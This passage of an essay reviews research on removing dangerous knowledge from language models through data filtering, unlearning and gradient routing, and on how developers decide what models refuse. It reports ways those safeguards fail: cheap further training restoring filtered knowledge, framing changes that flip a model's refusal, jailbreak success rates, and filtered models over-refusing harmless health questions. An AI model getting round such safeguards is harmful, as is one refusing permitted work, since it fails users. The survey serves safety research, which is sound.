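Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are harmful and a filter removes 150, of which 90 are harmful. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. The filter leaves ten harmful documents in the training data and removes 60 harmless ones. A stricter filter might catch the last ten but would probably remove more harmless documents too.

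The developer also has to choose how much text to remove at a time. Many filters remove whole documents. If a long article about farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, such a filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. A filter that works on single tokens can remove only the words about food poisoning.

### Removing documents about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They used the biosecurity part of WMDP as their guide, so the material they removed was proxy knowledge.

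Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the scientific papers in WMDP's forget set. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. In the second stage, a classifier examines the remaining documents and selects which to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, gives three simplified examples. A text on the steps needed to create a pathogen contains a listed term, and the classifier rejects it. Advice to cover your cough also mentions pathogens, but the classifier lets it through. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it skips the classifier.

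O'Brien and colleagues built several filters from these two stages. Their strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, about 35 million or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training and added the classifier only for the final 50 billion, which included more scientific text. An extra-weak filter used both stages throughout, with a much more lenient classifier. Even the most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

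The research group EleutherAI, which led the project with the UK AI Security Institute, lists the models' scores in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Guessing would give 25% on each of these tests.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Final-phase documents removed | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, options not shown together | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
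| Extra weak | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

There are two WMDP scores because many of the original questions can be answered using shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. They removed those questions from the multiple-choice test. In the other version, the model isn't shown the options together, and the option it rates as the most likely continuation counts as its answer.

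On that second version, the strong filter brought the model down to the level of guessing. The extra-weak filter achieved more than half of that reduction while removing less than 1% of the pretraining documents. The strong filter removed about nine times as many.

Many of those extra documents were harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. More than a third of the documents in that test were targets, a far higher share than on the web, so the list's precision on the real training data was presumably lower. Even the weak filter, with its classifier, removed a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A model can do without those, but the filter also removed a short Wikipedia article explaining what a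 combination antibiotic is, the sort of definition a nursing student might look up.

### Did ordinary biology survive?

O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately from the other MMLU subjects because they wanted the model to retain harmless knowledge related to what they had removed. They plot the result among their measures of general ability and describe the filters' effects on those measures as minor. They claim no apparent loss only for abilities outside biology.

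The biology test excludes virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped so much with WMDP. This sensibly avoids counting the same knowledge as both harmful and harmless, but the unlearning method CUT had done some of its worst damage in virology. The test therefore shows how the filters affected general biology, but not how much introductory virology the models lost.

The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to filtering. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and the model with the weak filter scored 54.1%. Removing biology papers should not improve this score by seven points, so much of the gap probably comes from chance differences between training runs. A loss of one or two points on MMLU could also be chance, and a real loss of a few points in biology would be hard to detect.

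In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, EleutherAI's team writes that it was surprised by how little it lost by removing roughly a tenth of the data. The team concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for general ability, but most of the tests could not have shown otherwise, because three of the four general benchmarks measure reading and common sense, which a model can learn from almost any text. Filtering too much would do the most harm to someone studying infectious disease.

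The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology, the filtered models scored higher on WMDP than before, but still below the unfiltered model. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues had added to a model after training. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models and not just suppressed, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

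### Removing the words about medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which made them too weak to test for dangerous abilities, so medicine served as a stand-in.

Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that CRISP uses to break a model's representations into features. They picked out about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active on it. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Doing this for the entire training collection would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier on a sample of labelled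 text. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

They filtered the flagged tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning:

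slowdown = C / C_match(L)

Here C is the computing used to train the filtered model, and L is that model's loss on medical articles, where a higher loss means worse predictions. C_match(L) is the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing.

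The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because the estimate extends the trend to models smaller than any that were trained. The computing used for the models spanned about two orders of magnitude, and 7,000 is nearly four. The difference between the two kinds of filtering is too large for this extrapolation to explain. Both kinds also became more effective as the models grew.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced the biology score, a small loss considering how much medicine the models had failed to learn. It had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. To compare the two methods more fairly, Rathi and Radford also trained models with 521 million weights, using filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two methods made models equally bad at medicine, the token-filtered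 models were better at biology.

The filtered models lost basic medical concepts along with clinical skill. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model trained with token removal described it as a result of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both filtered models talked about low temperatures. This would be a failure for a developer who wants a model to explain what botulism is without helping anyone misuse the toxin.

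### Why smaller units separate better

Medicine is scattered through ordinary writing. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's collection contained at least some medical tokens, so a document filter would have had to remove most of the collection to remove all the medicine. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so it discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in the documents it had not flagged.

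Some apparent entanglement comes from how people write. They discuss biology and medicine in the same documents, so removing those documents damages a model's knowledge of both, even if the model could have learnt one without the other. Token filtering separates the two better because it can remove part of a document and keep the rest.

Some of the remaining loss in biology is unavoidable if medical text helps a model learn biology. The loss could also come from filtering mistakes, since the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens and so must have removed some biology by mistake. Rathi and Radford found that better classifiers gave a better balance between forgetting medicine and keeping other knowledge, and that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

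Part of the result depends on the definition of medicine, which included virology, immunology and human physiology but excluded epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. Much of what a biology teacher would call biology was therefore marked for removal. With a different definition, the same model might have seemed to lose more or less biology.

Filtering training data in smaller units can separate subjects that appear in the same document, and sometimes in the same sentence, but it cannot separate two uses of a single fact, such as the one in the bleach warning.

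### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Biologists also use language models that learn from proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and scientists write it as a string of letters. The model learns by predicting letters that the researchers have hidden. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and removed viral proteins from their training data. Their broadest filter also removed closely related proteins from other organisms.

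Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. In a third task, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 on others.

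The models could learn about other proteins without training on viral ones, but what they learned still taught them something about viral proteins. The filtered models kept roughly a third of the improvement that came with size, though the plausible range is wide, from 13% to 60%. If dangerous and ordinary knowledge are related in the same way in language models, a developer could remove dangerous text without making the model much less useful to students, but the ordinary text would still teach it part of the dangerous knowledge.

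But proteins are easier to sort than sentences. A database records which organism each protein comes from, so a filter rarely has to deal with an entry that mixes viral and non-viral material. The effect was also uneven. Retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden letters.

Further training restored the lost performance, even in the largest model, for about 80 dollars' worth of computing. It also made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse, by more than the filtering had. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars. Such low costs are a serious weakness in a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. They matter less to entanglement, because the model had to learn the missing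 material again from new data.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering produces a model that nobody, including doctors and vaccine researchers, can use for the missing subject. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative called gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues worked on a similar method in 2025. The developer trains the model on all the data but guides the learning so that knowledge of the sensitive subject collects in a small, known part of the weights. Deleting that part before release should remove the knowledge.

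Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer can get two models from this, one that keeps the extra weights and might go only to trusted users, and one for everyone else. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model or teach the filtered one the missing subject afterwards. Rathi and Radford think teaching it afterwards would be reasonably cheap, because most of the benefit of filtering comes from the early part of training.

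Gradient routing may also handle labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a harmful document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Under gradient routing, the model may already use the reserved weights for that subject, so the missed document may mostly change those weights.

How much related knowledge is lost depends on what else is stored in the removable part. If an introductory lesson on viruses is labelled dangerous, its content goes into the reserved weights and is deleted with them, just as a filter would have deleted the lesson. Unlike filtering, gradient routing could also damage knowledge that the developer had labelled correctly, because the rest of the network develops alongside the reserved weights and could come to rely on them for ordinary biology. Someone therefore still has to decide which texts belong to the dangerous subject, and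 the model needs the same tests on neighbouring subjects as it would after unlearning.

### Removing a subject or one use of a concept

These experiments are evidence against a strong claim of inseparability in the weights, that a model cannot learn ordinary biology without also learning the related harmful knowledge. Models learnt most of biology with very little medicine, and learnt about ordinary proteins without viral ones. Leaving knowledge out of training separated it more cleanly than unlearning usually does, probably because a model that has never learnt a subject has not built its other knowledge around it. By Rathi and Radford's measure, token removal was also about 13 times harder to undo than RMU in their largest models.

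The experiments don't rule out the weaker claim that a model cannot lose the harmful use of a concept while keeping the concept itself, because none of them tested it. O'Brien and colleagues removed a broad area of biology and explicitly avoided deciding where to draw the line in dual-use cases. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a whole, including knowledge that nobody regards as dangerous. They call filtering "a blunt instrument" and think it is hard to get right for dual-use information, because their classifier selects text by subject and not by whether it makes a model more capable of harm.

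How well filtering would work also depends on the harmful skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it is effective against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but much less effective against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. This is partly because models that other researchers had trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models. If they are right, filtering should work better against specialised virology than against phishing or disinformation.

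Researchers could test this fairly directly with phishing. They would remove complete fraudulent messages from the training text, keep the definitions, news reports and staff training material, and then check whether the model could explain phishing and whether it could write a convincing message. It could probably explain phishing. It might well be able to write the message too, because a fraudulent email is mostly ordinary business English, which no sensible filter would remove.

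## Can a model without the harmful knowledge work it out, and can it still refuse?

Even if developers remove a text from the training data, or make a model forget it, the model may still be able to produce something similar. Removal may also make a model worse at recognising requests it should refuse, although the evidence is mixed.

### Rebuilding a deleted concept

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning cannot control what a capable model does. It illustrates this with a toy world of six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is anything big and striped that gallops.

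Suppose a developer does not want a model to reason about tigers, and deletes the concept completely. The model still knows what a cat is, and it still has the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to understand zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete some of these other concepts too, and the model might then stop understanding zebras.

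The model can use the explanation because of in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn from a prompt without any change to their weights. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of deleted knowledge in this way "ununlearning". In slightly simplified notation, they describe it as:

M(x) ≈ M̂(context + x)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and x is a question about the forbidden subject. M̂ with suitable context answers x roughly as M did without that context.

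A better unlearning method would not solve this, because even a model never trained on the material could learn about tigers from a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They doubt that filters can catch everything, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

Their paper reports no experiments, and its example is unusually favourable to the argument. In the toy world, the definition of a tiger contains everything about tigers. A real model that knew only that a tiger is a big, striped cat could not infer where tigers live or how many are left. The argument is therefore strongest for concepts whose consequences follow from their definitions, as in mathematics, and weaker for skills that depend on facts discovered by experiment.

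The example also depends on someone supplying the definition. Six features can form 63 combinations, and a model might come up with the one for big, striped cats, but nothing about the features shows that this combination is important. A user who can describe it already has the concept and needs the model only for what follows from it.

Barez and colleagues worry that a model might not need this help. They argue that a capability can arise from several harmless pieces of knowledge, so a model that has lost a dangerous skill might rebuild it from what it has kept. For example, a model that still understands basic programming might reconstruct a way of attacking software. They want tests of unlearning to check whether a model can reach the forgotten result indirectly, as well as whether it can repeat the forgotten text. Their paper is an overview of open problems, so it does not show how often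 this happens.

The filtering experiments give some evidence on each side. Larger protein models predicted viral proteins somewhat better than smaller ones, even though none had trained on them. But Rathi and Radford's models learnt a fair amount of biology without working out what botulism is. The largest had only 1.8 billion weights, so a more capable model might work it out. Rathi and Radford suggest that large models might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few given in a prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason at length before answering, which would give a safety classifier more to detect.

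### Controlling the data and controlling the answers

Bogen and colleagues argue more generally that removing data from a model does not control its answers, even when the developer removes exactly the right data. If a developer deleted every copy of a phone number from the training data, the model would still have learned what phone numbers look like and could produce the same digits. A model with no record of a person's health might also infer it from the records of similar people and the details in a user's prompt.

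Their example of an image model, CommonCanvas, is less clearly a case of inference. Its developers trained it only on Creative Commons pictures, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because the training data included people's own photographs of him. The example therefore mainly shows how hard it is to find everything that conveys a concept.

A developer can try to solve this by removing more. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer who wanted to be sure a model could not draw Spiderman might remove everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The model would then be useless for most other pictures. They see the same difficulty in chemistry, where people could derive some dangerous information from an ordinary school course, but deleting the whole course would remove far too much.

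### When the user supplies the passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested what their filtered models could do with information in a prompt. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial after reading the abstract. The filtered models saw only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and saw the abstract as well in the open-book version.

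The filtered models did well on the open-book version. O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it reads about the forbidden subject. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. But no safeguard in the study withstood someone who could both retrain the model and supply the passage.

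This result confirms the simplest part of the ununlearning argument, that a model can use information it never learnt in training. It doesn't show that the models could reason much beyond what they had read. The abstract was meant to make each question trivial, so a model only had to understand the passage well enough to find the answer. A test that made models apply the passage to a new problem would give better evidence of whether they could rebuild a missing skill.

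One reply is that a user who already has the passage gains little from a model that can read it. O'Brien and colleagues say much the same about models that search the web, since a person could use the search engine directly. This reply is convincing for the questions in their test because, if the questions worked as intended, a non-expert with the abstract could have answered them without a model.

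The reply is weaker when the document is difficult. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model explaining the details of harmful instructions to a user who already has them but does not fully understand them. The user gains something even though the model adds no secret information. A filtered model might be able to give such explanations if it kept enough knowledge of the surrounding subject, but the open-book test did not measure this.

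A model's ability to use supplied information can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a filtered model on its own servers and connect it to a library of dual-use material that only trusted users could reach. A vaccine researcher with access could then get help with a dual-use subject, while other users would get little. This would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because users could connect it to their own documents.

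### Does a model have to understand harm to avoid it?

Removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe in some ways. Barez and colleagues warn of blind spots, giving the example of a model that cannot recognise or avoid security weaknesses because it no longer understands them. Similarly, a model that had never learnt that bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas might suggest mixing them to someone who asks how to clean a bath.

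Most of the experimental evidence that models need to know about harm comes from research on toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful writing. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering such text out of the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity. Li and colleagues asked whether a model trained on toxic text would also be easier to stop from producing it.

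They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the online forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. Then they tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts a model's internal representations away from toxicity as it writes. The table shows toxicity on one set of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text (lower is better).

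| Training data | Steering | Toxicity (0 to 100) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean text only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean text only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its ordinary predictions worsened much less. Steering worked best at about 10% 4chan data, and larger amounts made the steered models more toxic again.

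Li and colleagues think the reason is entanglement. They first trained a tiny network that had to represent twelve features in only four dimensions, so that some features had to overlap. They measured the entanglement of each feature, i, as:

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j|, for any other feature j

Here v_i is a vector of length one pointing in the direction the network uses for feature i. The measure is 0 if v_i is at right angles to all the other features' vectors, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples.

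If large models behave in the same way, incomplete filtering could make harmful knowledge harder to suppress. The model would still learn a little about the harmful subject from whatever the filter missed, and this knowledge might be more entangled with harmless knowledge. The evidence from the billion-weight models is modest, however. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the models' internal representations were only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when 4chan made up 25% of the training data.

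The benefit also depended on how the researchers reduced toxicity. Further training on examples of good answers left toxicity at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one with 10% 4chan data. Training the models to favour preferred answers over rejected ones left it at 38.9 and 27.5. These experiments measured abusive writing, and the closest they came to measuring refusal was a test with 200 jailbreak prompts. The strongly steered models gave harmful answers to 46% of the prompts without 4chan data and 38.5% with it. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

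In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also wanted models to learn about harmful subjects without the original text, so they used an AI model to rewrite harmful web pages to explain the risks or give context. One page, which showed a postcard of a lynching, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. A developer could similarly turn a phishing email into a lesson on how to spot one. The method does not help with the bleach warning, which is already a lesson about the danger.

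With all the measures in place, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but over-refusal rose somewhat. Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful passages during training and steered the model away from the tag as it wrote, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the rewritten pages. Filtering alone seems to have achieved less. When O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered versions of these models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones.

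### Refusing medical questions without knowing medicine

Rathi and Radford expected their models to be worse at refusing questions about a subject they had not learnt. They took the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat, and trained them to refuse common health questions with a single sentence and answer general requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the experiment three times with different random starting points.

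When medical words were removed from the training text, the models refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model and were not noticeably more likely to refuse general requests. Models that saw the medical words but were not trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. Filtering whole documents worked badly, because those models refused general requests almost as often as health questions. They had learnt to refuse, but not to distinguish health questions from general requests.

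Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can detect unfamiliar material without understanding it. If medical words were absent from the training data, a question full of them looks different from anything the model has read, and the model can learn to refuse questions that look unfamiliar. This would also explain why removing the words worked better than letting the model read them.

A model can detect unfamiliar words without recognising danger. Almost all the questions the models learnt to refuse were harmless, and the subject they had to refuse was exactly the one the filter had removed. A model that relies on unfamiliarity might also refuse questions about other subjects that were rare in its training data, such as an obscure branch of law. The general requests may have contained too few unusual subjects to reveal this.

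Rathi and Radford also tested whether the models could distinguish subjects within medicine. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations of words from neurology and infectious disease papers. The filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at distinguishing medical from non-medical words, especially when they were larger, but did poorly at telling the two branches of medicine apart. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

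That would be a problem for a developer who wanted a model to discuss strokes but refuse certain questions about infections. The model would have little basis for deciding which questions to refuse, and it would also know too little about strokes to answer well. The test measured how well the models represented different words, not whether they could learn to refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about the other. But refusal training would have to rely on the same representations, so it would probably have the same difficulty.

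Refusals are useful even when a model cannot help a malicious user, because a false answer could still frighten or mislead a patient. Some of the filtered models' answers to health questions were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies, which they call propensities. They are trying to reconcile the research on toxic text with their own success in filtering biology. Propensities include being abusive and trying to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive, since it can use words and attitudes found all over the web, but it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

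They call this speculation, and no experiment has tested it directly. It fits the results fairly well, but so does Rathi and Radford's explanation, which is based on vocabulary. Toxic writing mostly uses ordinary words, so a model without toxic training data has still seen nearly all of them. Medical writing uses many specialised words, so even a model that doesn't understand medicine can easily recognise the subject.

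Their explanations differ for dangers that are precise but easy to describe in ordinary language. The reaction between bleach and ammonia is a specific fact, so on O'Brien and colleagues' account a developer could in principle filter it out. But a question about mixing cleaning products contains no unfamiliar words. If Rathi and Radford are right, a model that lacked the fact would answer it as an ordinary question about housework. Removing the fact would then make the model less safe for innocent users, and it would not protect anyone from a malicious user who had already read the warning on the bottle.

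A developer might need both filtering and refusal training because knowledge and propensities are distinct. Filtering can leave a model unable to give a useful answer but still inclined to try. Refusal training changes that inclination, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the two methods can work together when the developer wants to exclude a whole subject.

### Refusing because of ignorance or because of harm

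A model may decline a question because it does not know the answer or because answering would be harmful. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether models represent these two reasons in the same way. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. One question in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two were closely matched questions that a model should answer.

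They tested three widely used models and a version of each with extra refusal training. For each reason to refuse, they calculated the average change in the model's internal representation between the question it should refuse and the matching one it should answer. The changes for ignorance and harm pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A value of 1 would mean identical directions, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

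Son and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise one kind of refusal and tested it on the other. When trained on harmful questions, it was right 80% to 86% of the time on unanswerable ones. When trained on unanswerable questions, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time on harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. The signal that a model lacks an answer therefore poorly predicted whether a question was harmful.

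This is only indirect evidence about filtered models. Son and colleagues used models with ordinary training data. They also asked about people who do not exist, which nobody could answer, whereas a doctor could answer the questions that Rathi and Radford's models refused. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, which left out borderline cases. Still, the result fits the finding about branches of medicine. A model can have a reliable sign that a question is beyond its knowledge without being able to tell which unfamiliar questions are dangerous.

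A model may therefore be able to refuse all questions on a subject removed from its training data, but probably can't pick out only the harmful ones. A developer who had filtered out virology could train the model to decline every question about viruses, including a pupil's question about what a virus is. To answer the pupil and refuse only the dangerous questions, the system would need enough knowledge of virology, in either the model or a separate classifier, to tell them apart.

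## How do developers' rules separate explanation from instruction?

Developers who want a model to explain dangerous subjects without teaching people to do harm need a rule for how much it should say. The rule can depend on the topic, the asker's identity or apparent intent, the answer's level of detail, or the content's value to attackers and defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several of these factors.

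Three requests show how the rules differ. A student asks "What is SQL injection?" Someone else asks for a working SQL injection attack on a particular shop's website. Someone at home asks what happens if bleach and ammonia mix, and the answer is both an explanation and an instruction. The table gives the likely result for each request if a developer used each rule alone.

| What the rule looks at | Definition of SQL injection | Working attack on a shop's website | Mixing bleach and ammonia |
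|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Refuses if hacking is a banned topic | Refuses | Depends on whether the topic counts as housework or toxic gas |
| Apparent intent | Answers | Answers if the asker claims to work for the shop | Answers unless the asker mentions hurting someone |
| Level of detail | Answers | Gives an outline and advice on prevention | Has no safe outline to give, because the outline is the instruction |
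| Value to attack and defence | Usually answers | Usually refuses | Answers, because the warning prevents accidents |
| Who is asking | Answers everyone | Answers verified security testers | Answers everyone, or fails the householders who need the warning |

### Banning a topic

A topic ban is the easiest rule to apply, because a classifier only has to recognise the subject. A cover story gives an attacker little help, since it doesn't change the subject. Developers can also introduce a ban quickly. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched its Fable 5 model, and says that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

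Anthropic later narrowed the ban, but Fable 5.1, the next version, still passed requests about life sciences research to a less capable model. Anthropic had judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. When the possible harm is that serious, it can be reasonable to block many harmless questions until a more precise rule is ready.

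Topic bans are harder to justify in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that broad bans hinder legitimate defenders. A company has to look for weaknesses in its own software, as an intruder would, before it can fix them.

Sorting requests by attack technique, a narrower kind of topic, has a similar problem. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Three established schemes for describing cyberattacks put both in the same category. But plenty of ordinary Windows programs start automatically, and antivirus software would probably catch a malicious one. The Cisco request is less likely to be innocent, takes more expertise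 to fulfil, and concerns a device on which intrusions are harder to detect.

### Judging the asker's intent

A model can usually judge intent only from the user's own words, though intent seems the most natural thing to ask about because it distinguishes the student from the thief. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked for the same actions, which included copying files that might contain passwords and deleting the logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

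Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report the same weakness in o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it about the electrical equipment for setting off a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

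Stated intent is more useful as a reason to refuse than as a reason to help. People who want to do harm can easily claim to be researchers, but few harmless users say they are planning an attack. Under OpenAI's policy, if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to others. The same person can start again without mentioning the plan, so the rule catches only careless or impulsive users.

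### Limiting the detail in the answer

OpenAI's main alternative is to judge the answer instead of the person asking. Under its earlier policy, the model refused any request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and any request that closely resembled one. According to Yuan and colleagues, the newer policy asks whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", that is, materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance can do this, but so can troubleshooting, ideas for a crime, or someone's private data.

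The policy allows broad overviews of commonly known methods. For example, a user can ask which strategies car thieves find most effective and get a general account but not working instructions. This rule is fairly close to the distinction between definitional content and operational instruction, though it also depends partly on how well known the information is.

OpenAI trains its models to choose between three kinds of response. They answer harmless questions fully. When a subject is restricted but not forbidden, they give a "safe completion", which keeps to general information. When even that would break the policy, they refuse, briefly explain why and suggest something else. The model first learns from examples of good reasoning and answers, and then practises while a training algorithm rewards it according to this formula:

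r = h · s

Here r is the reward, h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a general account with advice on protecting a car might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and detailed instructions might score 1 × 0 = 0. The general account gets the highest reward, whereas training a model only to refuse or comply would not steer it toward that kind of answer.

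Multiplying the scores can also favour an answer that breaks the policy slightly, if the violation makes it sufficiently more useful. Such an answer might score 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is more than the fully safe account scored. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising help while strictly following the policy, but the formula by itself does not ensure strict compliance. How often a violation is favoured depends on how much borderline answers are marked down for safety.

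To test the method, they trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. They also compared GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, with o3. The test used about 9,000 of ChatGPT users' prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

Yuan and colleagues ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless questions that looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the two models were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions was roughly half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate (11.0%) or high (3.7%) risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

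Those last percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they measure how severe the failures were, not how often they happened. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. On biology, that comparison mainly shows a gain in helpfulness. Part of that gain comes from the scoring scale, which gives a plain refusal the lowest mark.

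An AI model scored these tests, but human reviewers reached similar results. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

### When a general answer is still unsafe

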